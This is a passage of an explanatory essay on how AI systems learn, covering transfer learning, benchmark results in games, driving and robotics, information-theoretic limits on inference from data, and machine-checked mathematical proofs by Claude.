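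Learning from rewards alone is very slow because, as Turing noted, rewards carry so little information. A pass-or-fail score carries one bit if the learner succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, because the learner could have predicted almost every failure. A network that starts from random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would learn almost nothing from the scores. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate until the scores become informative. Text and experience therefore work better together than Silver and Sutton's contrast between two eras might suggest.

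### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed *ARC-AGI-3* to test how well a system learns by acting. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan how to win. The games use no language and require only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist. The score depends on whether the player wins and how few actions it needs, so it is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

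People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, leading AI models scored under 1%, but scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. By then, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had also passed 97%.

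The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. The games provide the same information in both setups, so most of the points GPT-6 Astra lost in the standard setup came from failing to retain its experience rather than having too little of it.

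ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation and used them to plan its moves, which suggests that it had built a simple world model from its own actions.

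These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't learn efficiently by acting. They don't show that reading alone is enough preparation, because GPT-6 Astra's training wasn't limited to text or passive data and may have included practice on similar games. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. If pressing a button opens a door once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single test can be enough to learn what an action does. In Liu and colleagues' noisy systems, one result is weak evidence, so a model also has to choose how many more to collect.

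### Software and bodies

All the AI systems in this section acted in software, where mistakes did little harm and the systems could often start again. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a program at once. If a robot needed 30 seconds for each attempt at picking up a glass, 100 million attempts would take it 95 years, and some failed attempts would break the glass. Simulated robots learn faster, but only about forces that are simulated accurately.

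A learner can answer many questions about cause and effect no matter who or what carries out the action. An agent that can't lift a suitcase can ask a person to put it on a scale and report the weight, as children with spinal muscular atrophy get adults to move things for them. Relying on others works less well for skills that depend on constant adjustment. To carry a full tray across a moving train, you have to correct your balance many times before anybody could describe what went wrong.

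## Whether learning in one task carries over to another

A waiter who takes a job on a train already knows most of what she needs to carry a tray there, because she has spent years walking and carrying plates. The more that learning generally carries over between tasks, the fewer kinds of input a system needs. If little carries over, a model trained on everything written about robots will still have to learn from scratch how to pick up a cup.

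### Measuring transfer

A simple measure of transfer is the ratio

transfer = examples needed from scratch / examples needed after earlier learning.

Suppose a person who plays no instrument needs 300 hours to learn twenty songs on the ukulele, and a guitarist needs 30. The ratio of the first time to the second is 10. A ratio of 1 means that the earlier learning made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that it slowed the new learning, which psychologists call negative transfer. For example, someone used to a steering wheel may learn to steer a boat with a tiller more slowly than a novice, because pushing the tiller left turns the boat right. Transfer is called near when the tasks are alike, as with the guitar and the ukulele, and far when they are not, as with the guitar and algebra. There is no sharp line between near and far transfer.

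Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this for neural networks. They trained some networks on computer code from scratch and others on text first and then on code. Such further training on a smaller collection is called fine-tuning. They then calculated how much extra code a network without the text would have needed to do equally well. If D_F is the amount of code used in fine-tuning and D_T is the extra amount that the text was worth, the ratio is (D_F + D_T) / D_F. They found that

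D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of parameters and k, α and β are constants. For English text and Python code, α was about 0.18. Suppose that with one unit of code, the text is worth another ten, so the ratio is 11. With ten units of code, the text is worth about 15, and the ratio falls to 2.5. Earlier learning therefore helps most when data for the new task are scarce.

Even unlimited pretraining may not remove the need for data from a new task. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss on a new task as (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E, where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of data for the new task, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. As p grows, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero, leaving G, the transfer gap. If G is zero, enough pretraining brings the loss close to its minimum, E, with very little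 task data. If G is large, the model needs a lot of task data however much pretraining it has had. A large G would therefore slow learning, but it wouldn't limit how well the model could eventually do the task, as long as somebody could collect enough data.

### The teenager and the driverless car

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Financial Express says AI agents, by contrast, need millions of miles of simulated driving and thousands of crashes because they lack a world model. A teenager knows without trying it that driving into a brick wall will wreck the car.

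But the 20 hours are only the last stage of the teenager's training. By 17, a person has been awake for roughly 85,000 hours, more than 4,000 times as long. Those hours included running, cycling, crossing roads and sitting in the passenger seat, but many of them had little to do with driving, so 85,000 overstates the relevant training. To calculate the transfer ratio, we would need to know how long a person without this history would take to learn to drive, and nobody can run that experiment. If it took 2,000 hours, the ratio would be 100.

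The driverless car's side of the comparison is misleading too. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At 30 miles an hour, a teenager covers 600 miles in 20 hours, so Waymo's cars had gone 450,000 times as far. However, the cars could already drive themselves before they covered any of those miles. Injury crashes are also rare, so Waymo needed many millions of miles to measure how often its cars have them. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a far better safety record than that of a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

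Even so, the cars fail in situations that most new drivers would understand. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo had paused freeway service in May, partly because of construction zones, and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It then issued two recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that on 20 November the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane recall. Its cars continued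 to carry passengers on city streets.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". A person who has never driven past roadworks still knows from other experience what cones and police officers are for. Waymo's failures are consistent with the idea that driving data alone are a poor substitute for that knowledge, but they could also come from a narrower fault in how the software ranks hazards.

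A model that learned about many other things before driving is a closer counterpart to the teenager. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave general language models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and completed the course on its second, with the first attempt still in its conversation history. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% on its third and last attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past 6%. Astra's successful run covered 135 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds, less than one mile an hour. That is far from driving in traffic, but Astra needed only one failed attempt to learn the course.

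### Narrow practice and broad education in people

Experiments have mostly found that people don't transfer skills easily, though the teenager's quick progress might suggest they do. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of small rectangles until they became much better at it. They improved only about a third to a half as much on larger areas and other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share particular elements. This weakened the case for teaching Latin in schools to train the mind in general.

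Later studies of chess seemed more promising. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But few of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children may have improved because of the novelty or extra attention. In a 2020 review of 54 studies of music lessons, Sala and Gobet found almost no benefit to other abilities once they accounted for the quality of the experiments. Other researchers dispute how the two combined the results.

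Training in working memory, the ability to hold and update information for a few seconds, follows the same pattern. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications and found that people got better at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

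Schooling has wider effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. School lasts longer than chess lessons and is more varied, and a pupil who has studied many subjects is more likely to find that a new task has something in common with an old one. A teenager's life before driving is more like school than chess lessons, so the driving example is compatible with weak transfer from narrow practice.

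### Training a model on mathematics

Developers now give language models a lot of practice in mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether this practice helps with anything else. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, one copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, another copy wrote its own solutions, and training rewarded those with the right final answer.

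| Test | Before | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Coding | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Common sense about time | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
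| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy that learned by reinforcement also improved on every other test, although it had practised only mathematics. The copy that learned by imitation improved in science and planning but got worse on the remaining tests. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 models that other developers had trained.

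The transfer index is the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. A score that rises from 40% to 50%, for example, is a relative gain of 25%. The copy trained by reinforcement had an index of 79.6 for other reasoning tests and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning.

These figures overstate the transfer. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, while the gains in science, coding and medicine were between 7% and 37%. The first index would be about 15 without the planning test, and the second would be about 5 without the conversation test. Such low scores may also understate a base model's ability, because it often fails to answer in the form that a test expects. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to give a clear final answer. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in coding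 are harder to dismiss.

The same caution applies to the imitator's losses. Spotting invented facts is a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 50%. The imitator's score of 2.3% suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the knowledge.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed the model's next-token probabilities. Reinforcement learning changed them much less than imitation did, and the words it affected most included "But" and "So", which link steps in an argument. Imitation changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to reasoning. A model that learns from its own answers moves towards things it was already fairly likely to write, while a model trained by imitation has to match another model's way of writing. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that how much these probabilities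 change on the new task predicts how much a model forgets.

Training a neural network on a new task can make it forget an earlier one. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. This happens because the same weights store everything the network has learned. Developers can reduce the forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, so forgetting increases the amount of training needed but doesn't limit what a network can learn.

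How well reasoning practice transfers also depends on what a model learned beforehand. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in six areas. Mathematics, coding and science all improved after practice in other areas. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and reasoning about tables improved little unless the models practised those tasks directly. The researchers think this is because pretraining covers the first three areas far better. If so, practice in mathematics partly teaches a model to use what it already learned from text, and helps less with skills that the text barely covered.

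### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. David Ilić (2023) analyzed the scores of 1,232 language models with factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study intelligence tests. A single common factor accounted for 85% of the variation.

Scores on different tasks can rise together without any transfer between them, so this pattern doesn't establish strong transfer. Pupils at a well-funded school may do better in both French and chemistry because the school has good teachers for both, even if the French lessons didn't help anyone with chemistry. Likewise, a developer with a larger budget trains a larger model on more data of every kind. People's test scores also share a common factor, even though practising one kind of test does little to improve scores on the others. To show transfer, researchers have to change what a model learns in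 one area and measure the effect in another, as Huan and colleagues did.

### From pictures and text to robots

Robots provide a harder test of transfer, because text and pictures contain no motor commands. Most leading robot systems are now vision-language-action models. A developer starts with a model trained on images and text, then trains it further on recordings of a person steering a robot by remote control. The resulting model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. If transfer works, the model only has to learn the movements from the robot recordings, because it has already learned, for example, what a sponge is and what people use it for.

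The company Physical Intelligence tested this in 2025 with a model called π0.5. Its training data included only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, and more than 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, it did worse on all the tasks tested. Leaving out the web data hurt it most with unfamiliar objects.

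Extra data of one kind can also make up for a missing sense. An interviewee in Scientific American had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots had none and learned both tasks from video, but they needed people to show them a task hundreds of times. According to Epoch AI, most robot demonstrations feature a system fine-tuned for one task in one setting, so it may not be able to do the same elsewhere.

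Google DeepMind has reported transfer between robot bodies. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the company's smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a different shape and sensors. That is very little data, but to calculate a transfer ratio we would also need to know how many examples an untrained model needs.

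The company's next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November 2026. It learned from three kinds of robot data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026):

- demonstrations on real robots;
- thousands of simulated attempts, which the general model Gemini 4 Argon generated from camera recordings of real scenes;
- 5,000 hours of touch recordings of robots handling objects.

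In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. The head of the company that makes the robot said the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance on the factory floor (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026).

The pilot is good evidence of transfer from the laboratory to the factory, but the robot had trained for that job. The evidence for breadth comes from a laboratory evaluation on more than 200 tasks, from tying a bow to using a pipette, in which success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many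 things, a choice they wouldn't face if transfer were complete.

### Language models at the controls

Researchers have also had general models control robots without first fine-tuning the models on robot recordings. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had chat models control a simulated arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of the tasks. The models often reached the right object but rarely gripped it well.

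The models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed the movements. But on familiar tasks they did worse than MolmoAct alone, because they overruled it when it was right. The researchers also invented three tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. The strongest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts at these tasks when supervising MolmoAct. It could apparently recognise what a new task required, while MolmoAct provided the skilled movements.

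Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes a large advance in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra briefly led the robot benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Astra did this by specifying the gripper's positions directly. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that its lead depended on the mix of tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that needed some book knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths.

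The firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested nine models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, kept only its notes and the code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The test included no recordings of human demonstrations, so each model could draw only on its 50 practice runs and anything relevant in its earlier training. A separate controller kept the robot balanced.

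In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of nine models, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse without moving the packages, and Astra also got full marks on a toy piano and an abacus. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model lifted a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

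General ability predicts this kind of skill poorly. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines many tests of knowledge, reasoning and office work. But Astra scored 46.1 to Fable's 29.1 in the humanoid test, which gives partial credit, and also did much better in the car. A common factor that covers most written tests evidently leaves out something that matters for controlling a body.

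Longer jobs are harder still. *Robots' Last Exam*, a benchmark from late November 2026, tested nine models on 16 whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. None of them completed any job when controlling a robot with a body and two arms, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead. It also succeeded at 46 of 80 separate steps when each started from a prepared scene. At that rate, a model would finish a job with five independent steps only about 6% of the time, so moderate reliability at each step can look like complete failure.

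Some of the difficulty also has little to do with what the models have learned. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue fewer than one. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, engineers let Astra adjust a robot arm's speed and send several commands at once, without changing the model itself. Its success at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten attempts to all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

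### Household robots and cats

In July 2026, LeCun was still arguing that language models lack something basic, because machines can pass difficult written exams, yet no robot can simply be put to work in whatever home it is placed in, and none understands the physical world as well as a cat. The failures with laundry and dishes support him on handling objects. They don't support the stronger claim that knowledge from text is useless to a robot, because that knowledge helped models choose what to do, find their way and work out unfamiliar tasks.

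It is also hard to judge what a learner can get from its inputs by comparing it with a cat, because a cat inherits part of its skill and practises the rest all its life. The 5,000 hours of touch recordings used for Gemini Robotics 2.5 are less than a third of the time a four-year-old has been awake. Robots may still handle objects badly because they have had so little practice, or because current models make poor use of it. Nobody has yet tested this by giving a robot as much touch experience as a child gets while growing up.

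## Whether reasoning can make up for missing data

A learner that makes better use of its data needs less of it. Taken to the extreme, this suggests that a powerful enough mind could work out nearly everything from very little data. Information theory sets a firm limit on what such a mind could work out, but that limit rules out less than it first seems to.

### What the information bound rules out

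Suppose a friend hides a key under one of eight numbered flowerpots and leaves you a note with the pot's number. Rain has blurred the note, so you can tell only that the number is odd. Let W (for world) be the right pot, D (for data) the legible part of the note, and M (for mind) whatever you conclude. Before you read the note, there were eight equally likely pots, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Now there are four, or 2 bits, so the note gave you 1 bit of information about the pot, which information theorists write as I(W;D) = 1.

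The data processing inequality holds whenever the world can affect a mind only through its data:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

To prove it, count in two ways how much D and M together reveal about W:

I(W;D) + I(W;M | D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D | M).

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who has read the note learns nothing more about the key from hearing your thoughts about the note. I(W;M | D) is therefore zero, and since I(W;D | M) can't be negative, I(W;M) can't be larger than I(W;D). However long you think about the note, you will pick the right pot only one time in four.

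You could do better if you knew that your friend has a bad back and avoids the bottom shelf. But you would have learned that from earlier experience, which also belongs in D. A prior counts as data too, to the extent that evolution or an engineer has fitted it to the world.

No amount of intelligence can raise this ceiling, but it limits only how much a mind can know about which possible world it lives in, not how well it draws conclusions. Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,633, so the number is all the information anyone needs to identify the pair, yet most people would take a few minutes to find 89 and 97. With numbers of several hundred digits, the same task can take years of computing. Similarly, a proof adds no information to its axioms, because the theorem is true wherever the axioms are, but finding the proof can take centuries.

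A system that doesn't know something may lack the data or may not have done the reasoning. More reasoning can fix only the second problem, and it is often hard to tell from the outside which problem a system has.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a well-known case for the power of thought in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. Over a month and a half they send about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less data than a typical phone photograph contains. Humans, whose average IQ in the story is 140, study the pattern for years, and one of their two leading theories is that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space.

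Yudkowsky argues that people, including Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information their senses deliver. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from one frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

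Counting bits doesn't refute this claim. Yudkowsky accepts that each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But suppose a computer program that states general relativity takes 10,000 bits, and the learner initially gives the theory a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It then needs roughly 10,000 bits of relevant evidence to make the theory a serious contender. A single uncompressed frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 24 million bits.

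The difficulty is with the word "relevant". If a camera takes 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen 5.45 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 by the third. From three positions y₁, y₂ and y₃, a time t apart, the learner can calculate

acceleration = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / t².

From three video frames of a falling object, taken 1/30 of a second apart, a learner can calculate one number, the object's acceleration. The object falls 10.9 millimetres farther in the second interval than in the first, and dividing that by (1/30 of a second)² gives 9.8 metres per second squared. The learner can express the acceleration only in pixels and frames, because the picture contains no ruler or clock. It would also need a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant, since any three positions fit some constant acceleration.

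Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory of gravity differ by a fraction of about gR/c², or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where g is the acceleration of a falling object, R the Earth's radius and c the speed of light. An image with 1,000 lines shows an apple's fall to about one part in 1,000, and only if the apple falls across the whole picture, so the difference is more than a million times too small to see. Comparing many pixels would improve the precision, but by far less than a factor of a million. Even with a perfect camera, a learner that doesn't know the Earth's mass couldn't tell the two theories apart, because it could explain the difference by assuming a slightly different mass.

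### titotal's objections

Replying to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal grants that the first few images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turned a little between two frames, for example, points near its centre would shift more than points near its edge, and the learner could infer that it was seeing a solid three-dimensional object. But each further frame adds less, and after 2,000 frames of falling apples, the next one contains almost nothing new.

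titotal's best argument is that the frames would count against Newton's theory, never mind Einstein's. Newton held that all masses attract one another, yet two apples dropped side by side fall straight down and show no sign of approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's own figure is roughly a tenth of that because of an arithmetical slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Nobody films such an experiment by accident.

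Many other theories fit the frames. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or things might simply accelerate downward by nature. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the learner has to suppose that a body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies outside the picture.

titotal also included a trick in the post. The pictures of an apple and grass that readers had been studying came from computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

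### Forming a hypothesis and confirming it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would have general relativity "under direct consideration," perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. titotal takes that phrase to mean that the superintelligence would give the theory a fairly high probability, because even a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations without deducing them.

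Yudkowsky's ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that includes every hypothesis a computer could run. A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight. General relativity would then be under consideration before the learner saw any video, along with every other hypothesis. On that reading, Yudkowsky's claim that the learner would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple is true, but it would be true without the video. Nobody could build such a learner, because Solomonoff induction requires infinite computing power.

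How highly the theory ranks is a more useful question. For two theories A and B, the rule for updating is

P(A | frames) / P(B | frames) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(frames | A) / P(frames | B)].

If both theories predict the same frames to within the camera's precision, the last factor is 1, and the frames don't change the odds. If A's program is 100 bits longer than B's, A starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable than B and remains so after a million frames. Only the preference for simplicity can favor one theory over the other, so the odds depend on what counts as simple.

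titotal argues that simplicity favours a plain rule of constant downward acceleration, with no colossal body out of sight. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that the scheme charges for the length of the program, not for the size of the things it describes, and writing down an enormous mass takes only a few more digits. The learner also has to explain the whole picture. A short set of laws that produced light, fruit and grass as well as the fall might be simpler overall than a separate rule for each. This is a good reply, and physicists prefer unified theories for much the same reason. But it doesn't help general relativity against Newton's theory, because nothing in the picture needs the extra machinery.

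Even in Yudkowsky's story, reasoning alone doesn't settle which physical theory is right. After years of work on the first picture, two families of theories remain. Then the stars flicker again, and the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to discredit one of the two families.

Yudkowsky is right that people get far less out of their data than is theoretically possible. Mercury would have been a better example of this than the apple, because the relevant facts about the apple aren't in the frames. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein explained it (Science 2.0, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, 2026). The mathematics of curved spaces was also older than his theory, so a better thinker might have combined the two a generation earlier.

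### Where a system can generate its own data

In some fields, it is possible to check whether an answer is right without observing anything. In 2017 DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. It played about 44 million games against itself and became stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs at the time. Those games contained no information about chess beyond the rules, since the rules already determine which moves are best. Self-play let AlphaZero work out consequences of the rules and store what it learned.

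Mathematics is similar, with axioms in place of rules and a proof checker in place of the final score. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A system can therefore attempt a problem millions of times and find out with little computation which attempts failed, as AlphaProof did with the statements it practised on.

A simulation of the physical world contains only the physics that somebody programmed into it or that a model learned from recordings. A learner inside it can discover consequences of those laws that no programmer foresaw, but it can't discover that the laws are wrong. A model that trains on text it wrote itself has a similar limit. If nothing checks the text against the world, the data processing inequality applies at each step, so the later model can't know more about the world than the earlier one did.

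### A counterexample without new observations

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. Turning a globe moves most of its points, but the axis stays where it is and the plane of the equator turns within itself. The axis and that plane are invariant subspaces because the operator never moves a point out of them. Every operator has an invariant subspace if the space has complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, two or more.

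The problem is harder in infinite-dimensional spaces. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) explains that Per Enflo in the 1970s and Charles Read in 1985 found operators without invariant subspaces, but only on more general spaces. The question remained open for Hilbert spaces, which have the usual geometry of lengths and angles. Claude constructed an operator on a Hilbert space whose only invariant subspaces are the trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. It built the operator as the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite spaces, with very small disturbances joining the copies, and then showed that any other invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction.

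Anthropic released the argument as a five-page paper with 3,640 lines of Lean code. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample*, describes rebuilding the proof from scratch and running it through three independent checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem and not an easier one, which a checker can't establish by itself. Unchecked reasoning had already gone wrong on this problem in 2023, when Enflo and C. W. Neville posted preprints that reached the opposite conclusion.

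Nobody observed anything new about the physical world to get this result, but Claude did receive a new input, a draft OpenAI had posted on 27 September that solved a weaker version of the problem. According to CafeF, Claude read it on 5 November and had produced the proof by 14 November. By the data processing inequality, the draft added no information to the axioms, though in practice it probably saved a lot of searching. In mathematics, then, lacking an input of this kind can slow discovery, but a theorem that follows from the axioms can still be proved without it.

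The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two weeks earlier shows a similar mixture. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof with Claude on 20 November, and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the approach by analogy with a simpler case, and that Claude then went far beyond him. For example, Claude suggested repeating an operation about √X times for a sum of length X, a choice Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

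The formal proof is 17 million lines long. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he did not yet understand it, but expected to be satisfied with a proof that passed the computer's check. In a field where a machine can check its own work, it can evidently go far beyond what its human teachers had achieved.

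### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, thinks that success in mathematics won't carry over to the discovery of new physics. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Live yeast makes dough rise and this dough contains live yeast, so it will rise.
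- Induction gets a rule from many cases. Every dough with yeast has risen so far, so yeast makes dough rise.
- Abduction explains a surprise. A dough you made without yeast has risen, so there must have been wild yeast in the flour.

Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. A model with Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity from them. But he holds that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced those assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but not that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

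His example is Einstein's "happiest thought", from 1907, that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. From inside the box, the physicist can't distinguish this from standing on the Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

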